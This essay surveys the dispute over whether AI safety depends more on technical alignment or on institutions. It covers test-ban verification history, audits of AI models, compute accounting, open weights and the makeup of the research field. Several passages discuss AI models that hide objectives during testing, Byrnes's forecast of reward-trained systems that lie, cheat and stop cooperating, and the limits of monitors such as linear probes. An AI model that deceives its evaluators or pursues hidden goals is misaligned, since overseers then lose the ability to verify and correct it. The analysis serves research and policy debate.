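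Casper agreed that it is good to have level-4 laboratories, and said he had never argued against having alignment solutions. The example supports his view fairly well, because engineers solved the containment problem long ago and Byrnes's complaint about Wuhan concerns an institutional failure. However, the remark about making the technology cheap contains a better argument for Byrnes's side. Engineers can make a rule easier to enforce by making the precaution it requires cheaper, since the cost is partly a technical property and more laboratories will accept a cheaper precaution.

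Casper and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether the technical part is already done for AI. Casper thinks present methods are more likely than not good enough. *Foom & Doom 2* explains why Byrnes expects them to fail on future systems. Byrnes argues that today's language models learn mostly by imitating human text, so their pleasant behaviour resembles that of people who stay pleasant. Developers then train the models by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task. Byrnes thinks this favours whatever works, including lying and cheating. He expects a later kind of AI to learn from rewards alone, without imitation. Nobody knows how to write a reward that would make such a system care about people, and Byrnes expects it to be ruthless unless there is a conceptual breakthrough.

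Byrnes accepts that current language models are generally not plotting against their users. His argument that alignment is hard is therefore a forecast that the way AI works will change, and good behaviour by today's models is not evidence for or against it. A reader who doubts the forecast can still accept that institutions need something to enforce.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented that he expected today's coordination problems to last only a few decades. He described most of them as "things you can solve by being smarter".

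Casper suspected that this view rests on the idea that ordinary institutions will inevitably lose control to some small regime, or that they ought to. He thought that outcome was unlikely and warned that people can easily use the idea to justify harmful actions. Habryka denied holding that idea. He meant something closer to the way the internet and the spread of democracy forced governments to change how they operate.

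Greater intelligence would help with coordination problems that come from ignorance, but others come from conflicts of interest that both sides may already understand fully. In September 1962, for example, Soviet and American scientists agreed on a device for monitoring nuclear tests, but their governments could not agree on a treaty that relied on it.

### What an inspector can find out

A rule has little force if nobody can discover who broke it. Rivals do not want to sign an agreement unless each can check that the other is complying, because a side that cheats gains an advantage over one that obeys. The technical properties of an activity therefore limit which rules are available, since only some activities leave traces that can be detected from far away.

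In one well-documented case, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a permanent ban on nuclear testing in 1958. An explosion in the open air scatters radioactive debris across borders, where other countries can collect it. An underground explosion mainly produces a tremor, which in those years could be hard to tell from a small earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

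The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of its official history of the Kennedy years, describes the dispute that followed. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year were enough and that more would be spying. He welcomed the automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", that the scientists had agreed on. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, warned that the boxes could not replace inspections because too little was known about earthquakes in the Soviet Union. By December 1962 the Soviet side was offering two to four inspections a year, which it believed the Americans had proposed. The American negotiator insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten, in conversations held without an interpreter.

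On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out inspections. The negotiators turned to a narrower treaty, initialled ten days later, that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin. Underground testing continued for three more decades.

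The treaty covered almost exactly the tests that could be detected remotely, as the technical-limits claim predicts. But detection was not the only obstacle to a complete ban. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, recall that in 1958 an international conference of experts concluded after two months that a network of monitoring stations could verify a complete ban, with inspections if needed. The governments later disagreed about a handful of inspections. Kennedy also won his military chiefs' support for the partial treaty by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, so some opponents of a complete ban in Washington had concerns beyond Soviet cheating.

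Later events weaken the technical explanation further. Negotiators completed a comprehensive treaty in 1996, and its monitoring network has since detected all six of North Korea's underground tests. The treaty is still not in force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so. Poor detection therefore can't explain why there is no complete ban in force today, though it helps explain why a partial ban was so much easier to reach in 1963.

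A regulator can show by testing that an AI model has a capability, such as writing a working computer virus, but showing that it lacks a capability or objective is much harder. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had it. They consider behavioural tests adequate for checking bias or robustness to specified disturbances, but not for ruling out deception or hidden objectives.

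They call the resulting mismatch an audit gap. To measure it, they rank kinds of access to a model, from watching its behaviour, through reading the developer's documents, to examining its weights. They then compare the access that a law's evidence requires with the access that independent testers routinely get. None of the seven laws and guidelines they examine in detail closes the gap for all its claims. California's law on advanced AI, SB-53, does worst, because its claims about catastrophic risk require access that no independent tester now has at scale.

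Looking inside a model can help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. How useful such a probe would be to a regulator depends on how common deception is. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, a probe reading 100,000 responses would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so roughly ten in eleven flagged responses would be honest.

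Testers also need access to the model's internals to run a probe, and the law rarely gives them that access. That part of the gap is institutional, and a legislature could close it by granting access. Seth and Sankarapu think access would not be enough, because the methods for interpreting internals are too immature to close the gap on their own.

Many regulators do not yet require even the tests that exist, and a government that has never required an outside test has not yet reached a technical limit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only six of these provisions were in binding law, and only two imposed an evaluation on the model's developer, one in the European Union's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law. Self-assessment was the most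 common form of evaluation.

Computing power is easier to observe than a model's objectives, because training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips do and lets others check the record. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 7 million of those hours, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a secret training run that needs, say, 5 million. The survey also considers restricting the flow of data between groups of chips, so that the chips can still run models for users but cannot efficiently train a large model together.

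Most of the equipment for such checks does not yet exist in a form that rivals could trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between them, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. States could start on these with little preparation, but a determined cheat could probably get round the hardware until engineers have made substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches a similar judgement about attestation, in which a chip gives cryptographic proof of what it is running. Cloud companies already sell this as a security feature, but a version that could resist a state that physically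 holds the chips is still some way off, though getting closer.

Counting chip-hours also doesn't show whether the resulting model is safe. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors might prove that a model used fewer than some number of operations without anyone knowing whether that limit reduces the danger. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to confirm that a group of chips did exactly the work its owner declared, but not whether that work complied with the rules. An AI treaty that relied on these tools could limit the amount of computation well before it could rule out a hidden objective, much as the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground.

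### Power that depends on other people's work

Dependence on other people's work is a less visible restraint on power. In their account of gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues apply this idea to states, which need their citizens' work, but it also applies to individuals. For example, a ruler who wants to ignore a court needs police officers, clerks and bank employees to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. A machine that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle.

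The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) gives an industrial example of this in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, drawing on research by the historian Robert Ozanne. In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II was fighting a union of skilled iron moulders at the harvesting-machine factory he ran in Chicago. He spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone.

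McCormick's machines only had to work well enough to keep the factory running without the moulders. Similarly, people in some occupations might lose their bargaining power to AI well before it does their work better or more cheaply. That would make the danger more immediate than the general replacement of human labour that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The argument has two versions, which need different remedies. In one, an AI system that pursues its own goals no longer needs people. Byrnes argues that we should not expect such a system to obey the law out of habit. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that an agent which cooperates in the 95 per cent of situations where cooperation benefits it will also cooperate in the other 5 per cent. Most people cooperate even then, because they have social instincts. A system without such instincts would stop cooperating when it no longer benefited,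 so its values would matter more than the incentives around it.

In the other version, the AI obeys its owner perfectly, and the owner no longer needs other people. Aligning the system more closely with the owner's wishes would then make things worse. A developer might train it to refuse unlawful orders, as a conscientious official would, but owners would probably accept such a system only if a law or a rival forced them to.

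Dependence on people also affects verification. The checks that Baker and colleagues consider closest to ready rely on a large workforce, some of whom might report a violation. How well these checks work depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. A laboratory where AI did most of the research would need fewer accomplices and could more easily replace any whose loyalty was in doubt.

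One objection is that societies protect many people on whom nobody depends economically. Rich countries pay pensions to the very old and care for people too ill to work, and voters, courts and ordinary decency keep these arrangements going. But these countries, even oil-rich Norway, still need their citizens, so the arrangements have never had to survive in a country that didn't.

In Chicago, too, the outcome depended on more than the technology. Winner mentions police repression of the city's labour movement in the same years. The same machines might have led to a different result under a government that protected unions.

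### Files that nobody can recall

People who download a model's published weights can run them, alter them and remove the safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. A government can criminalize possession of the weights, but it cannot find every copy. This matters more to a rule on closed developers, who keep their weights private, when open models are close behind theirs.

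In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated that the most capable open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists their estimate in *Open-weight models* and puts the average gap at 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous skill on 1 January, and the law requires closed developers to block it. If an open model reaches the same level on 1 May, the law can prevent access to the skill for at most four months. If a regulator needs three months to notice the problem and issue an order, only one month of protection remains.

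How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill and the test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied in full, Epoch AI's four-month estimate would become nearly eight months. But some outside companies that host open models run them badly, which may make the models look worse in this comparison than they are.

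The gap also seems larger on the hardest tasks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a benchmark built from 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. It outperformed an earlier Chinese open model but failed at the most difficult levels, far behind the leading American systems. Its safeguards did not prevent it from helping with attacks. A rule on closed developers might therefore keep the most dangerous skills out of open models for longer than the average gap suggests, but once open models acquire those skills, their safeguards may do little to prevent misuse.

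A closed model's lead over open ones can be useful even if it lasts only a few months, because software companies could use the closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally good open one. A criminal with a copy of the weights also needs chips to run the model, and running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre, which inspectors can find more easily than a file.

Developers choose whether to publish their weights, so a law can forbid publication, although it cannot undo it afterwards. Such a law would have to bind open developers as well as closed ones, and no Western government could do this alone because several of the leading open developers are Chinese. The copying argument therefore raises the question of verification again, since each country would want to know that the others were keeping their weights private.

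Some writers worry about powerful AI spreading even if every copy obeys its owner. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario in which more and more people own obedient systems that can improve themselves, until one owner orders a surprise attack. The essay compares this to the nuclear standoff, which the world has survived so far with only nine participants, and suggests that a handful of governments with such systems might also avoid disaster for a time. One commenter replied that if the first attacker could win, the first owner could also prevent rivals from building such systems. The author agreed that the same capabilities could be used for either purpose, but feared that the worst owner would use them first.

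### What a technology requires

Winner distinguishes two claims about how a technology shapes the way people organise themselves. The stronger claim is that the technology requires a particular social order, meaning it cannot work in practice without it. The weaker claim is that the technology is strongly compatible with that order but can work under others.

Winner's clearest example of a requirement is the atom bomb. He argues that it is so lethal that any country that owns one, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, must put it under a rigid chain of command. His example of compatibility is solar power. Its supporters in the 1970s thought it suited local, democratic control because people can sensibly build it in small units. Winner agreed that it might, but expected the result to depend on the equipment's design and the institutions that brought it to people.

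How an object is used also matters. He observes that a ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, while the same ship at the dock needs only a caretaker.

Present AI systems, like solar power and unlike the nuclear bomb, do not seem to require a particular kind of control. A clinic, a secret police force and a hobbyist can all run the same open model. A company that serves a closed model from its own data centre can monitor every user, but it can also operate under a privacy law that forbids this. Open release and central hosting make some kinds of control easier without requiring any of them.

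A much more dangerous AI system could come closer to requiring particular political arrangements. If anyone with a copy could cause mass deaths, a society might have to either stop copies from spreading or watch everybody. "If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?" mentions universal surveillance as one way to prevent such systems from multiplying. Winner reports a similar fear about proposals to recycle plutonium as reactor fuel. Terrorists might steal the plutonium, so governments might respond with background checks, wiretaps and informers. After a theft, the case for searching the whole country without regard to people's rights would seem overwhelming.

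Winner also warns that people in power can present their own preferences as practical necessities. He asks whether an arrangement is an unavoidable response to a technology's properties, or whether a governing group imposed it for its own purposes. Comparing countries can help answer this. If very different regimes control their atomic bombs in similar ways, the bomb's properties are the more likely cause. Factories are a more doubtful case, because Winner cites assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as possible alternatives to the usual hierarchy. An AI company makes the same kind of claim when it says safety requires a few firms to keep the technology to themselves, and that claim needs similar evidence.

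### How institutions move the limits

Defenders of the institutional claim can answer all four arguments by saying that institutions choose which technical properties get funded and built. Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester illustrates this. Researchers at the University of California developed the harvester, and breeders produced a tougher, less tasty tomato to withstand it. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose. Winner attributes the machine to several decades in which public agricultural research tended to serve large businesses, rather than to a plot. Someone who looked only at the years when the number of growers fell might miss this history and conclude that the technology determined who could farm.

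Institutions' choices about what research to reward also contribute to some limits on AI governance. Seth and Sankarapu describe competing companies and governments that reward quick behavioural tests over slower work on a model's internals. They report that the largest laboratories other than Anthropic have turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer their models. If regulators still can't detect a model's hidden objective in ten years, part of the reason may be that few people were paid to work on the problem. By contrast, the American government began funding seismology on a large scale around 1960 to detect underground nuclear explosions, and this helped make the later monitoring network possible.

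The reply is weaker for some properties than for others. Baker and colleagues list specific engineering problems and suggest plausible solutions, so more funding would probably improve verification. Byrnes thinks alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough, and no government can schedule one. Research is unlikely to make a published file recallable, although a developer can decide not to publish it. As for dependence, a government could subsidise tools that assist workers instead of replacing them, but it would be working against firms' incentive to save money by replacing them.

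Winner argues that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because equipment, investment and habit soon make their choices hard to reverse. A government can still press manufacturers to build verification features into the next generation of chips, but it must replace the chips already in data centres or fit external devices to them. Baker and colleagues consider one of the main advantages of taps and sensors to be that they can be added to existing machines.

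## What AI safety researchers believe and work on

Besides defending institutions, Casper accuses many AI safety researchers of mistakenly thinking that aligned models would be enough for safety. To support this, he needs evidence that they believe it, or at least that they work as if they did.

### Who holds the belief

In the comments under the essay, Byrnes asked who specifically Casper was arguing against. He wrote that practically every technical alignment researcher he could think of talks about governance and about the competition that pushes companies to cut corners. He suggested only Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and put a question mark after the name. Casper replied, without naming anyone, that large parts of the field "act this way", whatever they say. He included most people who work on deception by models, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a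 model), and alignment methods meant to keep working as models become more capable.

Byrnes answered by pointing to what organisations in the field were doing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, had given up technical alignment for governance. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, now called Coefficient Giving, was probably spending as much on governance and outreach as on technical work. The careers service 80,000 Hours seemed to send about equal numbers of people into each. Byrnes admitted that he didn't know either ratio. He added that Casper's argument was circular if the "AI safety community" meant people who work on interpretability and deception, because those people do technical work by definition.

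The point about circularity is sound, but part of Byrnes's list is also technical work. It includes METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced models can do, and British funding for chips that could enforce rules about how they are used. An engineer who designs a chip for verifying a treaty does technical work because she is worried about institutions, but a count of job titles would treat her as evidence for Casper's view.

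Casper has some reason to distrust what companies say, since a company can easily praise regulation and still hire only engineers. Some public statements do come close to the belief he describes. In 2024, the new company Safe Superintelligence called safety and capabilities "technical problems to be solved through revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs", though its founders did not write that nothing else would be needed.

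### What the papers are about

Conference papers seem at first to support Casper. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers by title and abstract, all accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It classed 2,182 as safety papers and 4,226 as ethics papers. The annual number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers. Interpretability, red teaming and alignment training made up 72 per cent of the safety papers. Only 28, or 1.3 per cent, dealt with governance, strategy or the welfare of AI systems.

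Safety and ethics researchers also rely on different methods and evidence. A paper can count in several rows of this table:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

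Definitions account for part of the contrast. Silva defined safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, because AI companies use that definition in their safety frameworks. As a result, most work on discrimination counted as ethics. In the sample, 11.3 per cent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 per cent of ethics abstracts, though mentioning catastrophic risk alone did not count.

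The choice of conferences also matters, because a lawyer who writes about liability for AI would not normally submit the article to a machine-learning conference. Silva also found just 28 papers in total on controlling untrusted models, scheming by models, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. These are among the topics that AI safety researchers discuss most, so a small number of conference papers on governance doesn't prove that the field neglects it.

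*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an older review, used a broader definition and still found mostly technical work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research up to 1 November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers. The most common risk was noisy or unusual data, which can, for example, make a model misclassify an image. The rarest of eight categories was undesirable behaviour, which included the papers on existential risk. The most common method was to test new algorithms on data, and few papers tested robots or other physical systems in the real world.

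Yet when Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped the terms that occur together in titles and abstracts, the largest cluster concerned people, health, society, trust and accountability. Many researchers apparently mention society as the reason for their work and then build an algorithm. This fits Casper's description of how people act, but the reviewers' screening also contributed to the pattern, because it excluded papers that did not state a need for safe AI algorithms and papers too specific to one field of application. A study of how one hospital checks its discharge letters could have been excluded on both grounds.

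The field's earlier history also complicates the idea that engineering crowded out the study of institutions, because the philosophers who reasoned about a hypothetical superintelligence were not studying courts or regulators either. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that foundations and strategy fell from 67 per cent of the events it traces in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 per cent. It describes this as a move from philosophy to empirical work.

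Safety researchers might still learn about institutions from ethics researchers if they worked with them. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences, then studied co-authorship among researchers with at least two of these papers. They found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

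The divide is real, but Roytburg and Miller describe it more dramatically than some of their numbers justify. They emphasise that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two sides. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration would exist without any divide. Of the authors they analysed, 51 per cent had used keywords from both fields.

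Neither study compares technical with institutional research. Much ethics research is technical, and Silva classified only 4.3 per cent of ethics papers under governance and law. So a safety researcher who worked with an ethicist might work on a fairness formula and learn nothing about courts.

### People and money

Staff counts differ greatly from paper counts. One rough public tally for 2025 found about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same method gave about 300 and 100 for 2022. The non-technical share rose from a quarter to about 45 per cent, close to the even split Byrnes guessed. The numbers come from staff pages, LinkedIn and intuition, and the later list covers more organisations, so the growth is uncertain. People in policy jobs write memos and brief officials, which would explain why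 they hardly appear at machine-learning conferences.

Funding is harder to divide between technical and institutional work because it also pays for fieldbuilding, which means training and recruiting people, some of whom go into policy. The donor Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts the donor's total AI safety giving in 2025 at $409 million.

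The $58 million difference between the two figures isn't necessarily governance spending, because the larger figure seems to be the sum of two grant funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. The fund devoted to AI lists $324 million for 2025, less than the donor says it committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding alone. These accounts are not enough to calculate the ratio that Byrnes said he didn't know.

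Some other donors support work on institutions. Jaan Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made $35 million in grants in 2025, according to Manifund. His priorities include liability laws, data centre certification and committees that could veto AI projects. The Astralis Foundation expects to give about $100 million in 2026. Its priorities include AI safety in Asia and Europe, international cooperation in Asia and AI governance in Europe.

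Even an exact ratio would be a poor measure of what donors believe. Technical experiments need expensive chips and engineers whom AI companies also want to hire, while a legal analysis mostly needs a lawyer's time. A donor who thought the two equally important might therefore spend far more on the experiments. Civil servants, judges and university lawyers also do much of the institutional work without calling it AI safety, and no tally of the field includes them.

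### Why work and belief can differ

A technical researcher who read Casper's essay agreed with most of it. He said he did technical work because it was his comparative advantage, and that almost all of his donations went to governance. He thought, without much confidence, that most technical safety researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco were in a similar position. If he is right, Casper cannot infer their beliefs from their jobs.

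Casper's own explanation is that the field has always attracted highly technical people, who are trained to solve well-posed problems and naturally choose them. Practical barriers also push people toward technical work. Jobs in governance often require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, so a programmer who decides that institutions matter most may have no realistic way to work on them.

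Access to models also influences what people study. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a critical report on the field's organisation, David Krueger says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. Companies then review what their employees publish. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, said policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on work that may never be published.

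Casper suspects a further motive for treating the danger as technical: the companies that build AI are then the natural choice to solve it, and they gain money and power by doing so. This incentive is clear, but it explains what companies promote better than what their employees privately think.

Fashion and friendship may influence what AI safety researchers work on as much as policy does. Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, funders and company staff often share offices and social circles. Many researchers publish on forums instead of submitting to peer review, partly because the three months it takes is a long time in AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer models, is popular because of the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.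 Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of the donors it scrutinises.

Such insularity could lead many people to the same technical topic even if none of them believes technical work is enough. It is better evidence that people who build a component learn little about those who depend on it, which is the mechanism behind the stack fallacy. Researchers who mostly meet one another have few chances to learn how a benefits office or a court uses a model.

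### Safety results in other people's hands

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has followed debates about existential risk for about fifteen years, argues that whether technical safety work helps depends on who receives the results and what they do with them. A model that reliably obeys can help its user write code for a more dangerous one. Interpretability tools can help developers understand their systems and build the next ones faster. Critch thinks advances in alignment almost always speed up AI development, because a company that can make a model do what customers want has a better product to sell.

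He wants researchers to form an explicit model of the society around them, covering which companies and governments will use a result and for what. He suggests they might avoid this because a research area that was certain to help would free them from thinking about corporate ethics or geopolitics. He does not conclude that researchers should stop, or that faster development is always bad.

One reader objected that a person can reasonably work on obedience without such a model. If AI that nobody controls is a much larger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people, more obedience helps on balance, even if it speeds things up.

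However, that comparison is already a simple model of society. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making AI more obedient lowers the risk of losing control by 10 percentage points and raises the risk of disastrous misuse by 4. The research is then worth doing. If weak laws and reckless owners raised the misuse figure to 15, the same research would do more harm than good. The objector may be right about which case we are in, but judging that requires knowing something about laws and owners.

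Critch was writing for people who think technical safety work is inevitably beneficial, so he presumably knew some, but he doesn't estimate how many there are. Other researchers may never have considered whether it is. A researcher who hasn't asked who will use her work has no belief about the upper layers, so her mistake is closer to the framing trap that Selbst and colleagues described than to Sharma's fallacy.

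### The reverse charge

Scholars of ethics and governance are accused of the opposite, treating the technical layers as settled or trivial. Casper thinks alignment is more likely than not good enough already. He is a technical researcher and can hardly be ignorant of the problem. But evidence that governance is failing does not show that alignment is easy, and Byrnes complained that the essay mixed these two claims and should have been two essays.

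Roytburg and Miller report a milder criticism, which they call the scoping argument. Engineers complain that ethicists ask for "justice" or "inclusivity" without specifying what anyone should change in a model or its training. The ethicists may be underestimating the engineering, or they may be asking for a change to the organisation rather than the code. Roytburg and Miller do not judge whether the criticism is fair.

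More than two thirds of the ethics papers in the table above use automated metrics, which is evidence against the general charge that ethics researchers ignore technology. But only 2.2 per cent analyse a model's internals and 3.5 per cent design attacks. The rest mostly judge a model by its behaviour, which Seth and Sankarapu consider adequate for questions of bias but not for hidden objectives. The papers come from computer-science conferences, two thirds of them from conferences that don't specialise in ethics, so they provide little evidence of what lawyers and political scientists think.

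The laws that Seth and Sankarapu compared are stronger evidence. Several require assurances about catastrophic risk that no available test can provide, as one would expect if their drafters took verification for granted. But the drafters may have known the tests' limits and hoped that a legal requirement would encourage better ones.

A survey could test both charges more directly by asking each group how likely a catastrophe would be if its own field succeeded. Technical researchers would assume that every model did what its developer intended, and governance scholars would assume that every law they favoured passed but alignment research made no further progress. Very low estimates from the technical researchers would support Casper's charge, and very low estimates from the governance scholars would support the reverse charge. The survey would also have to ask how respondents spend their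 time, because people who give high estimates may still do no work on the other layer.

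## Experiments that change one layer and hold the other fixed

Finding out what a layer does requires changing it while the other stays the same, because a survey shows only what researchers believe about it. Several research groups have run such experiments with AI, for example by giving similar people different models, or by testing one model alone and then with users. Their results are easy to misread without a definition of "explains more of the outcome".

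### How the sampled range decides which layer explains more

Let outcome quality be t × i, where t is technical quality and i is institutional quality, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula and the numbers that follow are illustrative. Both layers are necessary, because the outcome is zero if either is zero.

Suppose a team studies four equally large groups of hospitals. All of them have good models, but their institutions range from poor to good, with these outcomes:

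| | Poor institutions (i = 0.2) | Good institutions (i = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Good model (t = 0.8) | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Slightly better model (t = 0.9) | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The spread of these results can be measured by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The mean is 0.425. Hospitals with poor institutions average 0.17 and those with good ones average 0.68, so both are 0.255 from the mean, or 0.0650 when squared. Hospitals with one model average 0.40 and those with the other average 0.45, so both are 0.025 from the mean, or 0.0006 when squared. The total variance is 0.0659, so institutions account for about 99 per cent of it, the model for about 1 per cent, and the interaction between them for the small remainder.

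A second team studies hospitals whose models range from poor (0.2) to good (0.9), but whose institutions range only from 0.7 to 0.8. The outcomes are 0.14, 0.16, 0.63 and 0.72, and the model now accounts for about 98 per cent of the variance. Models and institutions affect outcomes in the same way in both studies, but the teams reach opposite answers because they sampled different ranges.

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that the heritability of a human trait, the share of its variance associated with genetic differences, does not indicate how far a change of environment could alter the trait. He called the analysis of variance "local" because its result depends on which genotypes and environments are present in the population. A trait can have a heritability of 100 per cent and still respond completely to a new environment,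 as when doctors treat an inherited disorder of metabolism.

Lewontin also warned that removing one source of variation does not always reduce the total. In the second team's hospitals, for example, raising every institution to 0.8 would eliminate the differences between institutions but increase the variance from 0.070 to 0.078, because good institutions widen the gap between good and bad models. Lewontin made an exception for additive effects, where changing one factor has the same effect whatever the state of the other. The philosopher Northcott later extended the critique and argued that biologists should stop using the technique to measure the strength of causes.

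Someone deciding which layer to improve needs a different number, the gain from a small change to the current values. At t = 0.9 and i = 0.3, the outcome is 0.27. Adding 0.1 to i raises it to 0.36, a gain of 0.09, while adding 0.1 to t raises it to 0.30, a gain of 0.03. With this formula, raising the weaker layer always produces a larger gain than raising the stronger one by the same amount.

The layer that explains most of the variance may not be the one where an improvement helps most. In the second study, the model explains 98 per cent of the differences in the sample, but a hospital with t at 0.9 and i at 0.7 would gain 0.09 from a step of 0.1 in its institutions and only 0.07 from the same step in its model. Costs matter too, since a step of 0.1 may be far more expensive in one layer than in the other, and nobody has a common scale for measuring the two.

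The formula also assumes that good institutions are worth more when the model is better. The earlier hospital letters example had the opposite pattern, since review helped most when the model was weak. Experiments can determine which pattern holds in a given setting.

### The same model, alone and with a user

In a trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford reported in 2025, 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models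 named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group.

Better medical knowledge could hardly have helped, because the models alone already named the condition nearly every time. The loss of some 60 points should not all be attributed to the users, because the two conditions also differed in what the model was told. Alone, it received the full written scenario, whereas users decided what to type and often left out something important. A model trained to ask questions, as a doctor does with a vague patient, might recover part of the loss without any change in the user. The trial therefore shows that the problem lies between model and user, but not which of them should change. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may get more information from their users.

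*ChatBench* (2025) made the same comparison of users alone, models alone and users with models on questions from standard benchmarks. Users with a model often scored better than users alone but worse than the model alone. A large gap between two models tested alone could also become much smaller once people used them. A buyer who looks only at benchmark scores may therefore overestimate how much the choice of model will affect staff performance.

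The researchers then used the two separate scores to predict how well users with a model would do on each question. The predictions correlated with actual results at 0.55 when users first answered alone, and at 0.63 when they went straight to the model. Squaring these figures shows that the predictions captured about 30 and 40 per cent of the variance. Much of the rest may come from how people phrased their prompts and which answers they accepted, though some of it must be chance.

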